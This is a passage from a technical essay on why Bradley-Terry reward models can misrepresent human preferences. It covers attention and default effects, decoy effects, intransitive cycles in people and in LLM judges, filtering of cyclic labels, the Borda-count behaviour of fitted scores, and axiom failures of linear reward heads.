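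When attention differs between pairs, the choices usually fail the test. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and attention is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. Then 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. The cycle sum is 2 rather than 0, so no scores fit exactly. As in the example of Bertrand and colleagues, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, although the majority in every pair chooses the option with the higher reward. Without defaults, attention can weaken a preference but never reverse it, so this model can produce a cycle of majorities only if it also includes defaults.

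Comparisons alone can't separate the effects of reward, attention and defaults. If 73% of annotators choose A over B, the log-odds are about 1, and each row of the table gives a different explanation for that value.

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Attention | Default | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A is somewhat better, and annotators notice. |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | A is far better, but annotators miss most of the difference. |
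| 0 | 1 | 1 | The responses are equally good, but A has a more familiar format. |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | B is better, but A's format outweighs this. |

More labels would only give a more precise estimate of the log-odds of 1. Xing proves that the same holds for a whole dataset, where any rewards, combined with any attention levels, fit the observed percentages if we choose the defaults to make up the difference. If we assume there are no defaults, the rewards must rank each pair as the majority does, but the sizes of the gaps between rewards remain unknown. A larger reward model doesn't help, because the data don't determine the rewards.

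A reward model could include a term for the response shown first, like the term for playing at home in the sports models Fang and colleagues describe, provided the order is random and the dataset records it. Chang and colleagues instead show each pair to the judge in both orders and record a tie if the choice flips. Neither method removes a preference for a familiar format, because a response has the same format in either position.

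Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose the reward gap is either 1 or −1, and we want to determine which with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, we need at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1, even if we know the attention level in advance.

Distinguishing a close comparison from one the annotator neglected requires another measurement, such as response time. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The task had correct answers and involved no preferences, so the experiment shows only that response times can contain this information.

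### The other options on offer

The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two responses makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its score. The odds between two responses then don't depend on which other responses are available. This is Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The property fails in a standard example about travel. A city's commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus, then the bus company adds an identical blue bus. If the odds between car and red bus stay even, each option ends up with a third of commuters. But we would expect half of commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses. Two groups with fixed tastes, drivers and bus riders, are enough to explain this failure.

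Fixed rankings can't explain the decoy effect. Suppose people split evenly between a short answer A and a thorough answer B. We then add D, which is as long as B but contains errors, so it is clearly worse than B but harder to compare with A. Hardly anyone chooses D, but adding it can make B look better and raise B's share above half. If everyone had a fixed ranking of the three answers, adding D could draw people away from A and B but could not raise B's share.

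Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a model that allows both patterns. Every option $z$ in the set $C$ adds an amount $u_{xz}$, positive or negative, to the utility of option $x$:

$$P(x \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in C,\, z \neq x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in C} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in C,\, z \neq y} u_{yz}\right)}$$

For ten options, this model has 89 free parameters, compared with 9 for the usual model and 4,097 for a model that allows any probabilities in every possible set. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the 89 by giving each option two short vectors, $t_x$ for how other options affect it and $c_x$ for how it affects them. They set $u_{xz} = c_z \cdot t_x$, so the matrix of interactions has low rank.

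Pairwise choices can't reveal these effects. When $x$ and $z$ are the only options, the log-odds of choosing $x$ are $u_{xz} - u_{zx}$, so the data determine this difference but not either term. The table gives two versions of the model for A, B and D, and any interaction it doesn't list is zero.

| | No decoy effect | Decoy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of D on A | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of D on B | 2 | 2 |
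| Effect of A on D | 0 | −1 |
| A chosen over B | 50% | 50% |
| A chosen over D | 88% | 88% |
| B chosen over D | 88% | 88% |
| Share choosing A from all three | 47% | 26% |
| Share choosing B from all three | 47% | 71% |

The two versions agree on every pair, and the pairwise choices fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, but the versions predict very different choices when all three options are available. A reward model could therefore fit all its training comparisons and still mispredict which response people would pick from a longer list.

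Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of any single size cannot determine the interactions. With ten options, seeing choices from every pair and every set of three would be enough to determine them. They mention a related result for hidden groups of choosers. Even with just two equally large groups, working out each group's scores can require choices from sets of two different sizes.

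Data from two surveys of travel choices around San Francisco, with about 8,200 observations in total, were enough to firmly reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Low-rank versions of a model with interactions between the options also predicted held-out choices better than the unrestricted version, the usual model and mixtures of the usual model.

Travellers choose from the same few options repeatedly, but most responses in reward-model data appear only once, so a version for responses would have to compute the interactions from features. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) takes this approach to choice data in general and suggests following up the effects it finds with controlled experiments. Rankings like InstructGPT's might contain some of the necessary evidence, but only if developers keep each ranking together instead of splitting it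 into pairs.

### Adding the context to the input

The most direct remedy is to state the context and let the model read it. Pitis and colleagues score a response as $r((x, z), y)$, where $z$ might be a description of the user or a criterion for the answer. When the context is not given, the system has to infer it. Their analysis splits the error in a predicted score gap accordingly:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|$$

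Here $\Delta_z$ is the true gap between two responses in context $z$, $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of context $z$ given the prompt $x$, and $\Delta$ is the average gap over contexts. Hats mark the model's estimates. The first sum measures errors in judging responses within a known context, and the second measures errors in guessing the context.

Suppose half of the people who ask a medical question are doctors. Doctors prefer the technical answer by a gap of 2, and patients prefer the plain one by the same gap, so the true average gap is 0. A model that has both gaps right but puts the share of doctors at 80% estimates an average gap of 1.2. The whole error comes from the wrong share of doctors, so the first sum is 0 and the second is 1.2.

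A more detailed context makes the responses easier to judge but is harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context is just a statement of which response is preferred, and guessing the context is as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues found in their experiments that specific criteria helped more than scenario descriptions, which helped more than general user profiles.

To test whether models use context, researchers generated over 20,000 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo in which a second context reverses each preference. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, with one criterion favouring verified facts about nutrition and history and the other favouring economic effects on the food industry. A model that doesn't use the context can't do better than chance on such data. Existing models used the added context but sometimes gave it too little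 weight. A 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on this kind of data outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on the datasets tested. The researchers deliberately kept the examples clear-cut, so real contexts are likely to be harder.

Adding the context $z$ fully separates the groups A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, because each group gets its own scores. It can't represent a cycle within one person's choices for one purpose, because each response still has a single score for any fixed $z$. If $z$ also included the competing response, the model could match any table of pairwise preferences. But A would then have a different score for each response it was compared with, and reinforcement learning needs one reward for a response on its own.

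A reward model that uses context needs more information about each label, and usually more labels. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of a user, and Bose and colleagues used between 4 and 50 labels per new person. At 16 labels each, 1,000 people would have to make 16,000 comparisons. Part of the annotation budget could go to describing contexts instead. Pitis and colleagues suggest that this may use data more efficiently, since a prompt probably has fewer relevant contexts than possible responses, and one profile can inform many comparisons.

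## How often feedback contains such preferences, and how to test for it

Three labels can form a cycle for different reasons. One person may really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each of these preferences may have majority support in a group even though every member ranks the responses consistently. Or everyone may agree on one order but someone mislabeled a pair, in which case a single score per response could still represent what people want.

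### How many cycles errors alone produce

Suppose everyone ranks A above B and B above C, and each label has the same independent chance $\epsilon$ of being a mistake. With one label per pair, a cycle appears if only the A–C label is wrong, or if only the A–C label is right:

$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2(1-\epsilon) = \epsilon(1-\epsilon)$$

An error rate of 10% therefore makes 9% of triples cyclic. The maximum is 25%, which is what coin flips would give.

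Two annotators with this error rate disagree on a pair with probability $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, so the expected share of cyclic triples is half the disagreement rate. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time. They ranked responses, which rules out cycles, but if people with that level of agreement compared three responses one pair at a time, errors alone could make about 13.5% of triples cyclic. This is only a rough benchmark, since people make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones.

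### Cycles in one person's choices

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known attempt to produce cycles in individuals. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to pick the larger prize when they compared neighbours and the better chance when they compared the two extremes, which would make a cycle.

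Tversky screened 18 students and kept eight whose early choices leaned toward cycles. Each then chose 20 times within each of the ten pairs, and most showed the predicted pattern. Because he selected students for this tendency, the experiment is evidence that individual cycles can occur, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied in 2011 that even these data need not involve a cyclic preference. A person may have a consistent order in mind at every moment but a different one from one trial to the next. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, give the condition for such a mixture of orders. For up to five options, it can produce the observed choices exactly when every three options satisfy

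$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} + P_{CA} \le 2$$

where $P_{AB}$ is the probability of choosing A over B. (They write the inequality in an equivalent form.) It is easy to see why the condition is necessary: any single order agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so an average over orders can't exceed two either. A cycle with three probabilities of 2/3 lies exactly on the limit. One with three probabilities of 70% is beyond it, and no mixture of consistent orders can explain it.

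Regenwetter and his co-authors re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the supposedly intransitive data sets fit a mixture of transitive orders. Whether a person counts as intransitive can thus depend on the criterion. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object that the original researchers invented their own index of intransitivity, and reclassify the participants by two established criteria, the mixture of orders and weak stochastic transitivity. The latter requires that the majorities of a person's repeated choices form no cycle.

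The mixture explanation does not solve the problem for a reward model. A person who switches among the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B gives the same percentages as three groups who each hold one of them. Each order is rational on its own, but no set of scores fits the combined percentages.

More recent data mostly support the view that individual cycles are uncommon. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants were given sets of five artworks, five brands and five gambles, and chose between each of the ten pairs in a set 15 times. Most participants' choices fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity, including those of every participant with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a review, cites Regenwetter's work for the claim that violations of transitivity are relatively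 scarce. Bower and Balzano's data on the shapes of legislative districts also contained no cycles.

However, some evidence suggests that cycles can reflect real preferences. Suppose there are three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but A pays more than B, B pays more than C, and C pays more than A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Someone who always takes the gamble that is likelier to pay more will choose in a cycle without making any mistake. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Butler and Pogrebna ran experiments on gambles of this type, known as the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox, and concluded that the cycles they saw reflected intransitive preferences rather than noise.

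None of these experiments asked people to compare a chatbot's answers. They suggest that one person's preferences rarely form cycles unless the options are designed to produce them, but an annotator who weighs accuracy against length and tone could encounter similar options by chance.

### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Cycles on actual responses are easiest to measure with AI judges, because a language model can compare every pair cheaply. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user requests, and had a judge compare all three pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) reported a similar check with Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with several responses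 per prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a rate for GPT-4o on another dataset, Nectar. The judge graded each pair on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the mean of its probability distribution over the grades.

| Judge | Responses | Intransitive cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
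| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | UltraFeedback | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Nectar | 2.0% | *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For instance, Tripathi and colleagues count every case where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, which would include a tie between A and C. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well have lower rates, because in every study that compares two judges, the stronger one is more consistent.

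Most of these cycles could be due to error. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% that coin flips would give, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this judge couldn't tell the answers apart and relied on biases. An error rate of 8% per comparison would account for Llama 3 70B's 7.6%, and 12% would account for the smaller model's 10.8%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate ranged from 4.0%, when one of the three models being compared was clearly weaker than the other two, to 8.5%, when all three were about equally good. Errors would produce this pattern, but so would real cycles among answers that are good in different ways. Some of the cycles came from position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. Averaging over both orders reduced this bias but didn't remove all the cycles.

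Xu and colleagues also measured how far the judge departs from Bradley-Terry when its preferences don't form a cycle. They predicted the log-odds of each pair from the other two pairs and compared the prediction with the judge's probability. The gap in log-odds is the cycle sum, so their measure is a version of the cycle-sum test for single instructions. By this measure too, GPT-3.5-Turbo was about twice as inconsistent as GPT-4-Turbo.

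Averaging the judgments over all instructions removed the cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 models contained none. This helps leaderboards, which rank whole models, but not reward models, which have to score the responses to one prompt at a time.

An AI judge's ranking of two responses can also depend on which other responses it sees. Tripathi and colleagues showed the Llama 3 judges three responses, then replaced the third and checked whether the ranking of the other two had changed. It flipped in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When the replaced response came first in the prompt instead of last, these rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%.

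Song and colleagues gave 20 open-weight language models gambles from earlier experiments on people, and found substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many of them. They read the choice probabilities directly from the models at ten settings of the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Temperature divides the log-odds between two answers, so with a fixed prompt it can't reverse a preference or remove a cycle, but it can change whether a mixture of orders could explain the cycle. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at 80% each, the probabilities add up to 2.4, and a mixture of orders allows at most 2. At double the temperature, each probability falls to 2/3, so they add up to 2 and a mixture fits. The same preferences can therefore pass or fail this criterion depending on the temperature.

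### Cycles among majorities

Liu and colleagues prove that when at least three labelers rank $n$ responses, the probability that their majorities contain a cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. In the simplest version, each labeler's ranking is equally likely to be any of the $n!$ possible ones, independently of the others.

A short calculation gives a weaker bound of the same form. Three labelers can rank three responses in $6^3 = 216$ ways. The majorities form a cycle in only 12 of these, when the labelers hold A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B in some order, or the three reverse rankings. Random rankings therefore produce a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. If we divide 30 responses into ten groups of three, random rankings order each group independently, so the chance that at least one group contains a cycle is $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or 44%. With 100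 responses it is 85%. Both figures are lower bounds on the chance of any cycle, because they leave out cycles that run across groups.

With enough responses, some cycle is almost certain to exist, even though any given three responses have only a 5.6% chance of forming one. The damage to a reward model depends on how many triples are cyclic and how strong those cycles are, which the theorem doesn't cover.

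Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equally likely rankings are often unrealistic, and extend the result to what they call the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a top response with probability proportional to weight, removes it, and repeats this with the rest. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds as the number of responses grows, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the others.

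The cycles in this extension appear only because a few labelers are a noisy sample of the population. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a single score per response represents the whole population's preferences perfectly. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, adding enough labelers eliminates the cycles. They are an obstacle only if the model should represent the preferences of those few labelers in particular.

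Differences in quality also make cycles rarer. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of a majority cycle among three labelers drops from 5.6% to 1.1%. Annotators who share standards such as factual accuracy will tend to produce gaps like these. Neither version of the theorem covers a population divided into groups with different tastes, which can have a cycle however many people we ask. Liu and colleagues touch on this case with a simulation in which they chose the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the mixes were cyclic. Nobody knows whether real groups of annotators resemble a random mix.

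### Testing three responses

We can test whether people's preferences among three particular responses fit a score by collecting several labels on each pair and checking whether the cycle sum differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Suppose 30 people compare each pair, and 20 of them prefer A to B, 20 prefer B to C and 20 prefer C to A. If $k$ of $N$ labels favour one response, the estimated log-odds are $\ln\frac{k}{N-k}$, and their variance is approximately

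$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{N-k}$$

This assumes that the labels are independent, so that $k$ follows a binomial distribution. Here each pair has log-odds of 0.69 and a variance of 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.15. The cycle sum is 2.08, the three variances add up to 0.45, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.67. The cycle sum is 3.1 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (If all the labels on a pair agree, the log-odds are infinite, and the usual remedy is to add half a label to each side.)

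The number of labels needed follows from the same formula. If each preference in the cycle has probability $p$, the cycle sum is $3\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and its variance is about $\frac{3}{N p(1-p)}$. Setting the cycle sum equal to two standard errors gives

$$N = \frac{4}{3\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2}$$

An estimate exceeds its expected value only about half the time, so this many labels give roughly a 50% chance of passing the threshold. The last column lists the number of labels needed for an 80% chance.

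| Each preference in the cycle | Cycle sum | Labels per pair, two standard errors | Labels per pair, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.08 | 13 | 26 |
| 60% | 1.22 | 34 | 69 |
| 55% | 0.60 | 134 | about 270 |

Weak cycles take a great many labels to detect. When three equal groups have opposed rankings and reward gaps of 1, pooling their labels produces a cycle in which each option beats the next 52.7% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% by even two standard errors takes about 450 labels per pair.

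Passing this test doesn't establish a cycle of majorities. In the earlier example with 90% on all three pairs, about 28 labels per pair would put the cycle sum two standard errors from zero, although the majorities form no cycle. Establishing a majority cycle requires each of the three majorities to be clear on its own. That takes three times as many labels as the cycle sum does, or 38 per pair if each majority is 2/3 and 102 if each is 60%.

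The same caution applies to any reported rate of intransitivity. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* estimates that more than 70% of triples of professional StarCraft II players violate stochastic transitivity, but these violations are not necessarily cycles. A triple violates the condition if C usually beats B, yet A does at least as well against C as against B. A may well be the favourite in both matches, in which case the players can be ranked A, C, B without a cycle.

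If the same people label all three pairs, their labels are not independent, and resampling whole annotators gives a better standard error. This design can also distinguish a cycle in the pooled labels from cycles within individuals, because we can see whether each person's three choices are consistent. We would have to ask the same person again to rule out a slip, but they may remember their earlier answer. A developer who tests 1,000 triples should expect about 50 to pass the threshold by chance, even if every triple fits a score.

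### Why one comparison per prompt shows nothing

Typical preference data contain no loops of comparisons, so they can't be tested in this way. Suppose that for every prompt in a dataset, people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time, but the dataset compares only two of the three responses. Two thirds of the labels for each pair favour one response, and a score gap of 0.69 predicts that perfectly. A population with consistent rankings and gaps of 0.69 would have produced the same data. More labels on the same pair would only give a better estimate of the 2/3.

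Sorting responses into types, such as short, warm and detailed, creates loops of comparisons across prompts. But this tests average preferences between types, and averaging can hide cycles, as it did for the 20 models on AlpacaEval.

MT-Bench comes closer to what the test needs. It has 80 questions, each answered by six models, which makes 1,200 pairs of answers. Tripathi and colleagues count 1,689 human comparisons of the first-turn answers, or about 1.4 per pair, which is enough to close many loops but far short of 13. A dedicated audit with 26 labels on each of three pairs for 200 prompts would take 15,600 labels, which is affordable.

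### Filtering cycles out of the data

Developers who build large datasets tend to treat cycles as a quality problem. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. They expect cycles among nearly tied answers that differ in style but not in substance, in subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and in data that combine annotator groups with conflicting preferences. They estimate that about three quarters of pairs are objective, that about as many have low controversy, and that cycles cluster in the rest.

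Their pipeline begins with pairs that people have checked under a strict protocol. It repeatedly trains a reward model, finds the checked pairs that the model gets wrong, and sends similar pairs for relabeling. It filters the much larger remainder with a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels. A pair keeps its original label only if both the gold model and either a second reward model or a group of AI judges agree with it. The researchers say that, in cycles, this corrects or down-weights the labels that contradict the gold model. *ELSPR* (2025) applies a related idea to AI judges, removing non-transitive preferences from their training data.

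The gold model gives each response one score, so its rankings can match at most two of the three labels in a cycle. The filter therefore breaks every cycle, whether it came from a mistake or from people's actual preferences.

Filtering out labels that disagree with the gold model is an improvement if the cycle is a mistake, but it can be worse than leaving the cycle in if the cycle is real. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a two-thirds majority, and the gold model ranks them A, B, C. A reward model trained on all the labels would give the three responses equal scores. After filtering, the only labels left comparing A and C come from the one third who prefer A, so the new reward model learns to rank A well above C, although two thirds of people prefer C.

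Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded pairs may be valid and that their protocol may miss minority preferences. In this example, however, the majority's preference between A and C disappears. Their models beat earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, so the filtering removes a lot of bad labels. But the researchers observe that benchmark pairs tend to have a strong preference signal, and real cycles are least likely on such pairs.

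## What the fitted model returns when the preferences do not fit

Training produces scores even when no scores can match the preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows which scores these are. Each pair of responses has a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual share of people who prefer one to the other and the share the model predicts. The training loss is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Minimizing this loss means finding the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the actual preferences, with closeness measured on the pairs the developer chose to compare.

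### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take several responses to one prompt and let each have any score. Suppose the dataset compares responses $i$ and $j$ a total of $N_{ij}$ times, and $i$ wins a share $p_{ij}$ of those comparisons. If we raise $r_i$ slightly, the total loss changes at the rate

$$\sum_j N_{ij}\big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - p_{ij}\big)$$

At the best fit this rate is zero for every response, so

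$$\sum_j N_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j N_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of comparisons the model predicts $i$ will win, and the right side is the number it actually won. The loss is convex, so any scores that meet this condition for every response are a best fit. (A response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score, and its score keeps growing during training.)

The condition fixes only each response's total wins, so predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong if the errors cancel. Suppose there is a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. If all pairs are equally common, every response wins half its comparisons. Equal scores predict the same totals, so they are the best fit, although every pairwise prediction is off by about 17 percentage points.

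### The Borda count

When all pairs of responses are equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate, as the Elo ratings of Balduzzi and colleagues did. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, ranks candidates the same way. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Blue would beat each of the other colours by three votes to two, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences gives red the highest score, 0.31 above blue's. The model predicts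 that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

This result depends on green, which all five people rank immediately below red, as they might rank a slightly worse copy of red. Without green, blue wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both problems among the known weaknesses of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head and can change its winner when similar options are added. So a reward model can score an answer higher because the dataset also contains worse versions of it.

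In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when the data has hidden context, their term for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is. They also proved that this ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by average utility.

The two rankings can even be exact opposites. In the earlier example of two unequal groups, where a third of annotators strongly prefer A and the rest mildly prefer C, the average scores rank the responses A, B, C. The average win rates are 49% for A, 50% for B and 51% for C, so the fitted model puts C first and A last. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's, which a ranking by average utility requires and the Borda count does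 not.

### When some pairs are more common

Suppose the dataset compares A and B ten times as often as it compares either with C. For C, the condition at the best fit is

$$\sigma(r_C - r_A) + \sigma(r_C - r_B) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$$

which holds only if C's score is exactly halfway between the other two. If $g$ is A's score minus B's, the condition for A is then

$$10\,\sigma(g) + \sigma(g/2) = 10 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 7$$

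and the solution is $g \approx 0.59$. The model now ranks A first, C second and B last, although nobody's preferences have changed. Two thirds of people prefer C to the winner.

| Comparisons of A with B, for each comparison of any other pair | Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share preferring A to B | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 57% | 53% |
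| 10 | 0.59 | 64% | 57% |
| No limit | 0.69 | 67% | 59% |
| *Actual share* | | 67% | 33% |

By symmetry, B would rank first if B and C were the pair compared most often, and C would if C and A were. The developer's choice of comparisons therefore determines which one ranks first, since any imbalance between the pairs breaks the tie.

A dataset can compare some types of answer much more often than others, even though few developers would compare the same two answers ten times as often as other pairs. If people's preferences among short, warm and detailed answers are cyclic, and the dataset mostly compares short answers with warm ones, a model that scores answers by type will favour whichever of those two types usually wins.

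Unequal sampling can also correct an error. In the earlier example with three players, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, while B beats C 95% of the time. With equal sampling, the fit wrongly ranks B above A. If A and B are compared four times as often as each of the other two pairs, they get equal scores. If they are compared even more often, A ranks first.

None of this happens if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the best fit then reproduces the preference probabilities for every pair in the dataset, no matter how often each pair appears. The mix of pairs affects only how many labels are needed for a good estimate.

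They also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, one process generates the winning response and a separate, independent process generates the losing one. If the probability of generating response $y$ is $p_+(y)$ for the first process and $p_-(y)$ for the second, the preferences in the dataset fit the scores

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

This happens when a developer pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one and labels the strong model's answer as the winner. An answer that the strong model gives 4% of the time and the weak model 1% of the time has a score of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Such a dataset contains no cycles, whatever people's preferences are, because the labels depend only on which model wrote each answer. Conversely, any preferences that fit Bradley-Terry could have come from two independent processes of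 this kind. Independence fails if, for example, someone writes each winning answer by editing the losing one. Pukdee and colleagues treat a strong violation of independence as a warning that the formula may not fit.

To test the effect of more data, a small network was trained on samples of 128 to 131,072 comparisons from synthetic preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. As the samples grew, the learned scores approached those of the closest Bradley-Terry table, and their typical error relative to it fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted probabilities improved much less, with their average error falling from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6. For preferences that did fit the formula, the average error in the probabilities fell from 6.9 points to 2.8.

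The choice of comparisons matters on real data too. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on the same frozen embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a Skywork reward model. The head trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs was right 82% of the time, the one trained on SHP 78%, and the two trained on safety-focused datasets 74% and 75%. Because the Skywork model gives each response a single score, the test preferences contained no cycles, so these differences are not evidence about misfit. Pukdee and colleagues attribute them to how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test set, and to the size of the score gaps.

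### The condition for a linear head

With a linear head on a fixed embedding, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{i<j} N_{ij}\big(p_{ij} - \sigma(w \cdot (h_i - h_j))\big)(h_i - h_j) = 0$$

This is a vector equation with $d$ coordinates, so it imposes $d$ conditions instead of one for each response. Each condition requires the average value of its coordinate among the chosen responses to be the same in the model's predictions as in the data.

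A reward model with a linear head may not rank answers by their Borda count. Suppose length is the only coordinate for the earlier answers of 50, 200 and 800 words. People prefer the 200-word answer to each of the others 80% of the time and are evenly split between the other two. If all pairs are equally common, the chosen answers average 305 words. The best linear fit matches that average by giving length a small negative weight. It therefore ranks the 50-word answer first and predicts that 52% of people prefer it to the 200-word one, when only 20% do. If the model could give each answer its own score, it would rank the 200-word answer first, as the Borda count does.

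### Reversing a unanimous preference

A linear head can go further and reverse a preference that everyone shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two standards from the theory of voting:

- Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majorities agree with a single order of the responses, and some linear head can produce that order, the fitted head produces it.

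Even when each annotator ranks all the responses by their own linear score, so that the embedding contains everything anyone cares about, linear rewards fail both standards under Bradley-Terry training and under a wide range of other convex losses.

We'll call the two features in their counterexample "detail" and "courtesy". Two thirds of annotators value both equally. The other third want less detail and don't care about courtesy.

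| Answer | Detail | Courtesy | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups have opposite rankings, so on every pair the longer answer wins two thirds of the choices. Because this share is the same on all three pairs, the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, 0.47 apart. A linear head can produce these scores by giving detail a weight of 0.47 and courtesy zero, even though two thirds of annotators value courtesy.

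Now add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of the short answer has very slightly less detail than the original, and its gain in courtesy is twice as large as its loss of detail. Everyone prefers this copy: the majority because of the courtesy, the minority because of the brevity. But the fitted head gives courtesy almost no weight, so the copy scores lower than the original. The unanimous preference can't correct the weights, because the two answers are nearly identical and ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

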